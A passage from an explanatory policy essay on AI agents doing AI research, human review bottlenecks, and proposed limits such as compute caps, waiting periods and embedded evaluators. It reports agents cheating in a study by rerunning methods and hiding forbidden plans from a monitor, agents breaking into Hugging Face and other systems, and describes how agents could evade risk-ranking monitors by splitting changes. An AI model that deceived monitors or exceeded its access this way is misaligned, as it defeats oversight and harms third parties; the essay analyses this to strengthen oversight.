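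Even where people choose, agents can influence the choice. Working with Claude has given Anthropic's staff far more ideas, tools and simulations than they can pursue. Someone has to pick among them, and if agents wrote the list, that person is in much the same position as the executive with her two-page summaries.

### Approving results

Anthropic expects its engineers to stop writing code and only review it, but AI already does some of the reviewing. Claude automatically reviews proposed changes to the codebase before they can be merged, and Anthropic calculates that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

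In the study by Chen and colleagues, an AI system alone decided which methods to approve. A copy of Claude read the code for every proposed method, and no method could receive a score until it passed. This monitor was a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, but without a human. The agents proposed 1,601 methods, far more than people could have checked by rerunning them. A later search, also by AI, found cheating in 39 of them (2.4%). In 26 cases the agent reran the same method hoping for a luckier score, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. No cheating was detected in the winning methods. However, the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and the 2.4% includes only the cheating that the search found.

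These safeguards worked partly because an objective test showed whether each method had succeeded. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) is about research without such tests. Suppose a company has agents investigate whether its next model is safe, and combines their findings into an overall assessment. The paper argues that this assessment could be catastrophically wrong even if no agent meant to mislead anyone. If the agents make mistakes that people are bad at spotting, each finding may look sound to the person who approves it. The problem is particularly serious when the company decides whether to release a model or give it more access, because nobody has a benchmark for harm the model has not yet had the chance to cause.

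According to OpenAI, people still decide whether to scale up, pause or release its systems. Companies will probably hand these decisions over to AI last. But there are few of them, and they depend on thousands of smaller judgements that people may not have made.

### Fifty reviewers and 8,000 changes

Suppose an AI company has fifty people reviewing changes to its code. Each reviews for six hours a day and spends twenty minutes on a change, so together they check 900 changes a day. The company's AI agents make 2,000 changes a day, of which 1%, or 20, are harmful. If the company picks the 900 at random, the reviewers see an average of nine harmful ones a day. They recognise 60% of those, so they catch 5.4, and the other 14.6 of the 20 go through.

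A few months later the agents make 8,000 changes a day, of which 80 are harmful. The reviewers still check 900, still see nine harmful changes and still catch 5.4, but now 74.6 get through. The number they catch is

changes reviewed × share that are harmful × share of those that reviewers recognise

and the number of changes the agents make does not come into it. The company could truthfully report that its reviewers catch as many problems as ever.

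Reviewing all 8,000 changes would take about 445 people, who would still miss 32 of the 80. If the company instead held every change until someone had checked it, a human would be in the loop for all of them, but the queue would grow by 7,100 changes a day. If managers told the fifty reviewers to work fast enough to clear the queue, they would have two and a quarter minutes for each change. Anthropic already describes human code review as a bottleneck.

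Aiming the review at the riskiest work is more effective. Suppose the company has software that ranks changes by risk, and the top 900 include 72 of the 80 harmful ones. The reviewers now catch 43 a day, eight times as many as before, with no extra staff. But they depend on the ranking. If the software learned from past incidents, it may give a new kind of harm a low rank, and then no human will review it. Agents could also learn how to get a low rank, for instance by splitting one alarming change into ten that look routine. Random review catches fewer harmful changes for the same effort, but agents cannot plan around it.

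The company could therefore keep some random checks. Suppose it gives them 100 of the 900 places, and the 800 riskiest changes still include 72 harmful ones. The random checks would select one of the remaining eight about every nine days, and reviewers would recognise one as harmful about every fifteen days. That is far too slow to stop the harm, but it would eventually show that the ranking misses some harmful changes.

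AI could also help with the checking. If a tool explained each change well enough to cut a review from twenty minutes to five, the reviewers could check 3,600 changes, 36 of them harmful. They would catch 21.6 of the harmful ones if they stayed as alert as before, but experiments on overseers suggest they might not. If they came to trust the explanations and recognised only 15% of the harmful changes, they would be back to catching 5.4.

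Alternatively, an automated reviewer could read every change first. If it caught a third of the harmful ones, roughly the share of past bugs that Anthropic's reviewer would have caught, it would stop about 27 of the 80. People checking 900 of the remaining changes at random would catch between three and four more. The automated reviewer would then account for nearly nine-tenths of the harmful changes caught, so the company would need to know what it misses. If the reviewer and the agents that wrote the changes are copies of the same model, the reviewer may well miss the same problems the agents did. People would therefore do best to spend some of their time testing the reviewer with planted errors, which is a different job from reading code and doesn't grow in proportion to the number of changes.

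### What outsiders can't see

Neither Anthropic's June account nor OpenAI's September account gives the figures needed to do this calculation for a real company: how many changes a person reads, how long that takes, and what share of the harmful ones people recognise. The accounts also do not show how often people reject research directions that agents propose. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would let federal evaluators ask for some of this information. In September, Anthropic proposed tracking how much AI research AI performs and how well the company oversees its agents' actions, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

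Some of the existing figures also depend on AI judging AI. Claude's success rate on Anthropic's most open-ended tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026, but a copy of Claude judged which sessions had succeeded. OpenAI also used an agent to classify its sessions. This is hard to avoid because people could not read so many sessions, but an error that the judge shares with the agents would not show up in the results.

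Outside measurement is improving, but the public can check little of it. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR see internal data and interview staff, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but it says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. The model abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026).

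### Is a runaway loop near?

A runaway loop would be recursive self-improvement in which each step is faster than the last. Anthropic describes three possible futures: progress stalls, AI agents do most of the work while people keep setting directions, or models design their own successors. It thinks the second is most likely but does not rule out the third.

Several people close to the work expect AI to build its own successors soon. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a greater than 60% chance that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.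 Companies have commercial reasons to make such forecasts, but Amodei used his to argue for slowing down.

METR's assessment gives the forecasts some outside support. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent more. Ryan Greenblatt, who models AI progress, had expected AI to speed up research by only 15 to 30% this year. Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away.

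Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replies that METR gives AI too much of the credit. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and a company whose researchers have become more productive has good reason to buy more of it. Tadepalli uses a formula of Greenblatt's in which

progress is proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labour here includes the work of agents. If agents quadruple the labour and compute stays the same, progress roughly doubles. It quadruples only if compute quadruples too. When Tadepalli accounts for the growing supply of compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls from METR's 80% to less than half. If that is right, limits on research compute would slow the loop more than METR's figures imply.

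The formula doesn't rule out a runaway loop, however. With compute fixed, ten times the labour would still give about 3.5 times the progress, and a hundred times the labour would give more than twelve times. A limit on compute would stop the loop completely only if extra labour became useless without more compute. Better research also gets more out of the same compute, and Sherburn's results suggest that models are already learning to get the same answer from fewer experiments. But some experiments are slow however well they are designed, such as those that look for a bad habit that appears only after a model has worked for several days.

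Others doubt that agents can do the remaining work. Zitong Yang, who wrote a doctoral thesis on self-improving AI before joining OpenAI, told Der Spiegel (2026) that self-improvement still depends on humans, partly because of the question of where an AI system's goals come from. But Jeff Clune, another researcher in the field, told the magazine that solutions to all the obstacles exist and only need refining. In November, Epoch AI tried six leading models on its own staff's tasks, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in an article on how well Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra do real work.

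Anthropic responds to such doubts by arguing that great ideas are rare in AI, and that most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which agents do well. This seems true of the past few years, and it means that research could speed up a lot before agents acquire good judgement. It is a weaker argument for AI development without people, because somebody still has to notice when the whole approach is wrong.

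The evidence for a large acceleration is stronger than the evidence for any particular date for a runaway loop. METR's finding that no bottleneck is in sight matters most here, but it is among the hardest to check because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Human review is an unusual bottleneck because a company can remove it by no longer requiring review, without having to wait for more supply as it would with chips.

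## Would limits on self-improving AI keep people in charge?

A company that finds human review too slow can drop it, unless someone outside the company has the power to object. Between September and December 2026, several politicians and one chief executive proposed limits that would give outsiders some of that power: bans, licences, caps on compute, and waiting periods before a new model may help build the next one. None of these was law by 9 December 2026, though Anthropic had adopted a short waiting period of its own.

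| Limit | What it covers | Who decides | Human decision it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban (the Sanders–Casar bill, a California moratorium) | Building superintelligence, or letting AI improve itself | The legislature | Whether to build such systems at all |
| Licence (Ro Khanna's proposal) | Training and releasing each frontier model | A new federal agency | Whether a particular model should go ahead |
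| Compute cap (California's SB 27) | The share of a company's compute that goes into AI research and training | The California legislature, and later a state agency | How much AI research happens at once |
| Waiting period (SB 27, Dario Amodei's outline, Anthropic's own rule) | Using a new model to help build its successor | A legislature or agency, or at Anthropic the company itself | Whether a new model is fit to work on the next one |

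### Bans

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar, would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development. The government technology news site MeriTalk reports that Sanders introduced the bill on 3 September 2026, while *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that lawmakers unveiled it on 23 September. If Congress does not pass the bill before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

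According to MeriTalk, the bill defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This seems to cover much more than the uncontrollable machine Sanders worries about. The best current models already match most people at many kinds of writing, programming and mathematics, and the definition doesn't specify whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert. A court might find that several companies had already built what the law forbids. This is a serious problem because a company could face dissolution, which the bill calls the "corporate death penalty", and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison.

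Under the ban, Congress rather than companies would decide whether anyone may build superintelligence. Nobody would have to supervise a superintelligent system, because building one would be illegal. The pause on other development protects less, because a new federal agency could end it by adopting weak rules.

California's moratorium would be temporary. Lawmakers introduced it on 7 December 2026 as part of a package that also deals with human oversight and emergency shutdown, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). It appears to be SB 11, which Mowshowitz lists among that day's bills as an outright moratorium. When a temporary ban expires, legislators have to decide again, and by then they may know more. But companies can keep buying chips during a ban on self-improvement, so the work might resume at a faster pace than before.

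Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes any general pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls it "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replies in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that governments should pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. The two disagree mainly about how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. Lifland thinks it will take many years, longer than any waiting period would provide, while Amodei seems to expect a moderate slowdown to be enough.

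### Licences

Ro Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act would let companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI continue developing AI, but they would need a new agency's approval before training a model and again before releasing it. The act was still only an announcement on 29 September 2026, according to Stan. It would also require liability insurance and make it a crime for employees to disable safeguards or knowingly deploy an unauthorised system.

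The licensing official would do much the same job as the executive who signs off training runs. The official would be more independent, because their pay wouldn't depend on when the model comes out and the head of the project couldn't dismiss them. But the official would know less about the company, and if AI agents wrote the application, the official would be judging the agents' work by the agents' own account of it. Licensing suits large training runs, because there are only a few each year. It is much less suited to the thousands of small experiments behind each run, where agents make most of their choices.

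A licence also requires someone to decide whether a model is safe enough. Amodei wants governments to be able to block training or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk. Lifland agrees they should have this power, but expects constant disputes about how to use it, because nobody can yet assess these risks well. This is one reason the AI Futures Project is interested in caps and waiting periods, which an official can apply without deciding whether a particular model is safe.

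### Caps on research compute

SB 27, Senator Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act, contains a cap and a waiting period. Attorney General Rob Bonta and two campaign groups sponsor the bill. As of 7 December 2026, Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* lists it as a proposal that the legislature has yet to consider.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who support SB 27 and have advised one of its sponsors, describe its compute limit in *Analyzing SB 27*. From 1 April 2027, a "very large frontier developer" could use no more than a set percentage of its compute for frontier research and development, which includes training, experiments and running AI agents. The bill does not yet specify the percentage. The limit would apply to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on such work in the past year and have trained at least one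 model with more than 10²⁵ operations.

From July 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services could limit the pace of progress in other ways or require companies to devote a minimum share of compute to safety. It would first have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal.

The formula Tadepalli uses for research progress gives a rough estimate of a cap's effect. Halving the compute for experiments while keeping labour the same would slow progress to about 73% of its former rate. But agents now do much of the labour, and the cap would also cover the compute they run on. If all the research labour halved too, progress would slow to half its former rate.

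A cap could also help human reviewers keep up. In the earlier example, about 75 harmful changes a day got past the fifty reviewers. If a cap halved the agents' output, the same reviewers would still catch five or six a day, and about 35 would get through. But a cap would not stop the company from dismissing half its reviewers.

Because the cap is a percentage, it also allows more research computing as a company grows. A company with 100,000 chips and a 30% cap could use 30,000 for research. If it bought another 100,000 to serve customers, it could use 60,000 for research. A company with many customers could therefore do more research than an equally careful one with few. Mowshowitz notes that Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, likes other parts of SB 27 but worries about fractional compute caps. A limit on the absolute amount of compute would avoid this problem, but legislators would have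 to revise it as chips improved.

### Waiting periods

SB 27's other main limit applies to any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. For a set number of days, which is also still blank in the bill, a very large developer could not use the model to automate frontier research, or use the model's output to materially improve how it builds frontier models. During that time, it could still train the model further, test it, sell access to it or use it for safety and security work.

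The waiting period restarts whenever the developer changes the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so a company could not get around it by training a model a little, waiting, and then training it a lot more. But a company that retrained a model to stop it from cheating would also have to start the wait again. Until the wait ended, the company would have to do research with an older model, which might cheat more. Legislators could exempt safety fixes, though companies would then want to call every update a safety fix.

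Amodei published a similar proposal on 30 November 2026 and called it a speed limit. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future models, and a qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. The wording sensibly exempts minor updates, but a company could avoid the wait by releasing a series of models that were each slightly better than the last. Five successive improvements of 4% would compound to almost 22%.

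Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of this wait, which it calls an experiment. It applies to each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). Amodei said the wait could grow over time (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*). No outsider can enforce it, and Anthropic could end it at any time. Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (dates from Parekh, 2026, *AI*).

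Neither Amodei nor SB 27's waiting period limits speed directly. That would require a way to measure speed, whereas a waiting period only requires counting days. In an August debate collected in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, one participant admitted to having "no idea" how to measure speed. The debate also showed how little some supporters want to slow down. The policy writer Dean Ball, who signed an open letter calling for AI companies to be able to pace their work, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's.

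### What a waiting period buys

A waiting period adds fewer days than it lasts, because researchers carry on working with the previous model. Suppose the next model would take *L* days to build with the previous model's help, and the new model makes research *s* times faster. Without a wait, the work takes *L*/*s* days. With a wait of *w* days, researchers get through *w* days' worth of work at the old speed and do the remaining *L* − *w* at the new speed. The total is

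*w* + (*L* − *w*)/*s* = *L*/*s* + *w*(1 − 1/*s*)

so the wait adds *w*(1 − 1/*s*) days. This holds as long as the wait ends before researchers would have finished the next model at the old speed.

| New model makes research faster by | Days added by a 14-day wait | By a 60-day wait | By a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1 | 5 | 8 |
| 1.5 times | 5 | 20 | 30 |
| 3 times | 9 | 40 | 60 |
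| 10 times | 13 | 54 | 81 |

The right value of *s* today may be close to the top of this table. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take METR's assessment to mean that AI has sped up Anthropic's progress by about 1.7 times. That figure compares progress now with an earlier period, but *s* compares a new model with the one just before it. If the previous model had already sped up research by 1.5 times, the new one would improve on it by a factor of only 1.13, and a 60-day wait would add about a week.

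The wait slows research more as AI progress speeds up. If AI doubles the speed of research over a year, a company whose models are always 60 days out of date does research about 11% more slowly than it could. If AI doubles the speed every 60 days, the company works at half speed. A compute cap, by contrast, slows research as soon as it starts. This is why Lifland and colleagues think the two limits in SB 27 work well together.

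Waits also add up over several generations of models. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who wants Anthropic to stop altogether, supposes that it takes six more generations to reach an AI that nobody can stop. Six waits of 14 days would then delay that AI by 84 days. He generously assumes that research stops completely during each wait. If research continued, the total delay would be about 56 days if each model made research three times as fast, and 28 days if each made it one and a half times as fast.

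The AI Futures Project has a more detailed model, in which the speed of research changes as AI improves. Lifland uses it to estimate that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the group's model as far as superintelligence and found that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The simple formula gives a similar delay for the 60-day wait, 120 days over three generations at *s* = 3.

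Anthropic's separate delay to its next training run appears to gain even less time. Lifland estimates that postponing the run by six weeks delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic did not stop its other research, so its staff and agents can keep improving their methods during the delay, and the postponed run can use those improvements. By comparison, a 14-day wait would add about five days to every generation at *s* = 1.5. The two figures measure slightly different things, but restricting what a new model may do seems to slow progress more than starting its training late.

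Gould and Bostock point out that none of these delays is nearly as long as the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in September. Lifland and colleagues think SB 27 as a whole might cause a delay of about a year, but call this quite optimistic.

These estimates depend on how quickly AI takes over the hardest parts of research. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) changes one assumption in the AI Futures Project's model, so that AI improves more slowly at judging whether a good test result reflects real value. Without any pacing, the model then projects that AI will outperform top experts in February 2029, compared with June 2027 if this judgement improves as fast as the rest of AI's research skill. Slow progress in judgement would keep *s* low, so a wait would add less time, but people would also have more time without one.

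### Is self-improvement possible to define?

A ban on self-improving AI has to distinguish forbidden work from ordinary work. Amodei points out that companies have used AI for years to make calculations on their chips more efficient and to write code for filtering data. Full recursive self-improvement, with no human involved, is at the other extreme. Khanna's ban on models that "recursively self-improve" could apply to much of the work in between. A company might also argue that the ban covers none of its work, since its engineers started every project and so no model improved itself.

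SB 27 partly avoids this problem because its rules depend on how much compute goes into research and how old the models doing it are, not on who makes the decisions. But it still has to define research. Suppose an engineer asks a new model to speed up the software that answers customers' questions, and the company then uses the same software in training. The new model has improved how the company trains models, though perhaps not "materially". Safety work raises a similar question. A training method that makes a model more honest, like those Chen and colleagues' agents looked for, may also make it better at research. Lifland and colleagues call the bill's definition good but somewhat vague.

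A law can work even if its terms are vague. Tax authorities decide every year what counts as research, because companies can claim tax credits for it. But companies claiming the credit want as much of their work as possible to count and have to produce records to prove it, whereas under SB 27 they would want as little as possible to count. The bill would work better if it treated compute as research unless the company could show otherwise.

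Superintelligence may be harder to define than research. A regulator can look at what a team is doing, but a ban on superintelligence depends on what a system could do, including after someone modifies it. The company would learn what the system could do mostly by building and testing it.

### Relabelled compute

SB 27 would count operations and let each developer choose how to measure them. Lifland and colleagues warn that a developer could pick the method and assign its chips so that it reports the lowest possible share for research.

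For example, a company might own two types of chip and count twice as many operations for type A as for type B for the same amount of useful work. This could happen if it counted each chip's theoretical maximum and type A rarely got near it. Suppose research makes up 40% of the company's useful work and serving customers makes up the other 60%. If the company ran research on type A and served customers with type B, it would report that 57% of its compute went into research. If it swapped them, it would report 25%. Only the second arrangement would be legal under a 30% cap, though the company would do the same research in both.

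The legislature could fix this problem by prescribing a method of counting. It would be harder to stop a company from mislabelling what its chips are doing. A large training run would be hard to hide because many employees would know about it, but small experiments and agents are easier to pass off as customer service or testing.

Independent checks on the companies' compute reports would not start until October 2028, a year and a half after the cap. The penalties are only civil, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation or an unspecified percentage of yearly revenue, whichever is higher. Until legislators set the percentage, the only certain maximum is about $365 million a year per violation. A company that spends several billion dollars on research might accept that cost to stay ahead.

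### Work that moves elsewhere

A company could also do its research with models the law doesn't cover. SB 27's waiting period applies only to models above 10²⁵ operations, and the cap might exempt smaller models too. Lifland and colleagues consider this exemption one of the bill's two main weaknesses. They think methods are improving so fast that, during a wait of several months, a new model just below the threshold could already outperform the older, larger models a company would be allowed to use. The company would then do its research with that model, and the wait would achieve little. They recommend removing or revising the exemption.

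A developer could also avoid both limits by acquiring research from another company. The developer may sell access to a new model during the waiting period, so a start-up could use the model for AI research from the first day while the developer had to wait. The start-up's work would not count towards the developer's cap either. The developer could then hire the start-up's staff or buy its results. To prevent this, the law could treat research that a developer pays for or acquires as the developer's own.

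Moving the work to start-ups has drawbacks. Few start-ups have enough compute to test ideas at the scale of a frontier model, and the law would also cover any start-up that spent over $1 billion on such research and trained a large enough model. A limit can slow the industry down even if some companies partly evade it. Competition with China is a harder problem, and so is the possibility that Congress overrides state laws. The draft Great American AI Act would do that for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*.

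Timing may matter more than any loophole. According to White, the California session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027, less than three months before SB 27's start date. Lifland and colleagues call this schedule very fast for a legislature but possibly too late. They have tried to predict when AI will become so good at research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, gives a 50% chance that this will happen by May 2027, and the others expect it later that year. If these forecasts are right, the rules would start just as the work they are meant to slow became fully automated. Mowshowitz, who also thinks there is little time, says he would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier, for fear that the government would implement it badly or too aggressively.

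### What people do with the time

The first warning sign came 60 days before the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face began to peak, which is almost exactly the shorter of Amodei's two waiting periods. OpenAI's staff had time to prevent the attack, but nobody put the warnings together and stopped the test.

A waiting period helps only if someone is assigned to examine the new model during it. SB 27 would allow a company to test the model during the wait, but the company could also spend those weeks selling access and preparing experiments for the day the wait ends. Amodei's outline addresses this problem better because it would also require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally. Combining the two rules would guarantee the assessors time to work, with less pressure from researchers who want to start using the model.

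How long the wait should be depends on what people need to check. METR and Redwood Research had six days at OpenAI for their limited investigation of the attack. Fourteen days would allow something similar for a new model, if the investigators were ready when training finished. But a test for bad behavior that is slow to appear might take five days. If each result determines what to test next, the tests have to run one after another, so there is time for two in 14 days and twelve in 60.

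People could also use the time to understand the research itself. In ronbodkin's model, human researchers divide their time between carrying out ideas, judging experiments and overseeing agents, and pacing adds the job of understanding the work and answering for it. With two more months, the executive who signs off training runs could ask her staff to reproduce the results behind the agents' proposal, and could reject it if nobody could explain why the new rewards worked.

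A serious defect of a fixed wait is that it ends on the same day whether or not the tests have found a problem. Under Amodei's outline, an agency could extend the wait, but only if it learned of the problem in time. A stricter rule would keep the new model out of research until the wait had ended and a named person had approved its use, with the test results on record. That person would need to be free to refuse, and the company would have to bear the cost of any further delay.

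## How could a government see what happens inside an AI company?

An agency can refuse a licence or extend a waiting period only if it learns that something is wrong, and only the company has most of the information it would need. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face could see the break-in, but OpenAI had the records that showed who was responsible. No federal agency had any advance knowledge of the break-in, according to Rep. George Whitesides' *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*.

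From outside an AI company, officials can test its released models and estimate how many chips it has bought. They can't examine models it hasn't released, read records of what its AI agents did, or find out what worries its staff.

Even a company that publishes a lot decides what the public sees. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, which METR read. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording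 was accurate, but a legislator who relied on it could easily have thought the company was further from doubling its research speed than it was.

Several channels could narrow this gap. They differ most in who checks the information and in whether anyone has to act on it.

| Channel | Status on 9 December 2026 | What the company or its staff disclose | Who checks it | What follows from a bad finding |
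|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Introduced in Congress | Estimates of AI-driven development, to federal evaluators who ask | The evaluators, who could also ask how the company made the estimates | Officials know sooner, but the sponsor's summary lists no penalty |
| Monthly reports under SB 27 | Introduced in California | The company's models and its division of compute, to the public | Independent evaluators, from October 2028 | Fines, and possibly further limits from a state office |
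| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Voluntary | Internal records and systems, and conversations with staff | The evaluators themselves, within the access Anthropic gives them | The evaluators can publish it |
| White House Accord | Signed, voluntary | Evidence on whether safety controls work, to an outside auditor and a board committee | The auditor | The board committee should see that the company fixes the problem |
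| Employee reports under SB 53 | Law since January 2026 | Dangers that certain employees have noticed, to officials or managers | Whoever receives the report | An investigation, if officials open one |

### What federal evaluators could ask

The federal government already tests some models, but companies decide whether to submit them. Under a voluntary framework that the White House reviewed with AI companies in early August 2026, a company can hand over a model up to 30 days before its public release (Goryachev, 2026, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*). By then the company's staff may have been using it for months. The government has kept the framework's rulebook private, so the public can't judge how demanding the tests are (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*).

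The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which Whitesides and his co-sponsor, Pat Harrigan, introduced in August 2026, would also let federal evaluators ask companies about how they develop AI. The bill will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. It would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing centre, to track how well AI systems can research and develop later models. Federal tests before release would have to measure this ability directly. Evaluators could also ask a company to estimate how much work is done without human review and to explain how it made the estimate, but a company could avoid these questions by not signing a testing agreement.

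The figure for unreviewed work is probably the most useful thing in the bill, but a company could lower it without improving its oversight. In the earlier example, fifty reviewers checked 900 of the 8,000 changes that AI agents made each day, so the company would report that 89% of changes had no human review. If managers rushed the reviewers through all 8,000, the figure would fall to zero, but each review would be worse. The company could also count projects instead of changes and, if a person had approved each project at the start, again report zero unreviewed work.

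This is why the evaluators' right to ask about methods matters as much as their right to ask for the number. They would learn more if they also asked how long a typical review took and how many planted errors the reviewers caught. But receiving an estimate doesn't let them check the underlying records, and the sponsor's summary doesn't describe any power to inspect them.

In its blueprint for a federal framework, OpenAI argues that the federal government has resources no private company can match, such as classified intelligence and expertise in nuclear, chemical and biological defence. This is a good argument for having officials test what information about weapons a model can provide, since a private auditor may not be allowed to know which answers are dangerous. It is a weaker argument for having them judge automated AI research, because most experts in that field work for the AI companies.

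### California's monthly reports

According to White, SB 27 would require frontier developers to publish monthly reports on their models and on how they divide compute between safety research and making AI more capable. Anyone could then see if a company shifted compute from safety to faster development. The public can't see this under SB 53 because its summaries are confidential.

A report on compute shows how much work a company does, but not whether the work is going wrong. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking one test among many, and their compute use would probably not have stood out in OpenAI's total for July. The attack also peaked over three days, so a monthly report would have been too slow to help anyone stop it.

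Until independent checks begin in October 2028, the public would have to trust the companies' figures. One recent case suggests that companies may not welcome the checks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR planned to examine how Anthropic split its compute between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic may have had a harmless reason. Still, a verifier with a legal mandate would not have to accept such a decision, as an invited evaluator does.

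The state could do more about a bad report than federal evaluators could about a bad estimate. White reports that the state's Office of Emergency Services could limit the deployment of frontier models.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside examiner who works inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called on every frontier company to accept such evaluators, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says they could watch a model being trained, follow the decisions about it and talk to the staff. That would let them notice problems that nobody had thought to report. An embedded evaluator at OpenAI could have asked the on-call staff in June why they thought the alert was harmless.

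Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September. On 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had also started giving METR employee-like access. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that six people from METR now work at Anthropic and can publish their conclusions without a company veto.

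Having to show records to an outsider can expose problems even before the outsider reads them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in July the company searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did in a session) for cases in which its models had reached the internet during hacking tests. It found three incidents of unauthorised access to other people's systems. In August, while preparing transcripts for METR, its staff found a set that the search had missed, which led them to a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic deserves credit for reporting this, but it had overlooked a break-in for seven months.

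Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. A person who spent one minute on each would need about 153,000 hours. The METR team that assessed Anthropic's research between August and October had the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, or about 1,100 hours. Embedded evaluators therefore have to rely on AI to find the records worth reading, and that AI should preferably not be a copy of the model whose records they are checking.

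Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. In his November outline for legislation, Amodei made embedded evaluators one of five principles, so he wants the law to require them. SB 27 would require less. Its independent evaluators would verify the monthly reports, which involves checking figures but not necessarily sitting in on decisions. A law on embedded evaluators would have to specify which records and meetings the evaluators can access, and when they must report their findings to the government. Anthropic's evaluators can publish a serious finding, but publication doesn't oblige the company or any agency to act on it.

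### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump prefers for AI. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should establish:

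1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment, and that keep it from hacking or otherwise entering systems it shouldn't.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls, monitoring and detection work, and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work.
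4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone involved in the other layers and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

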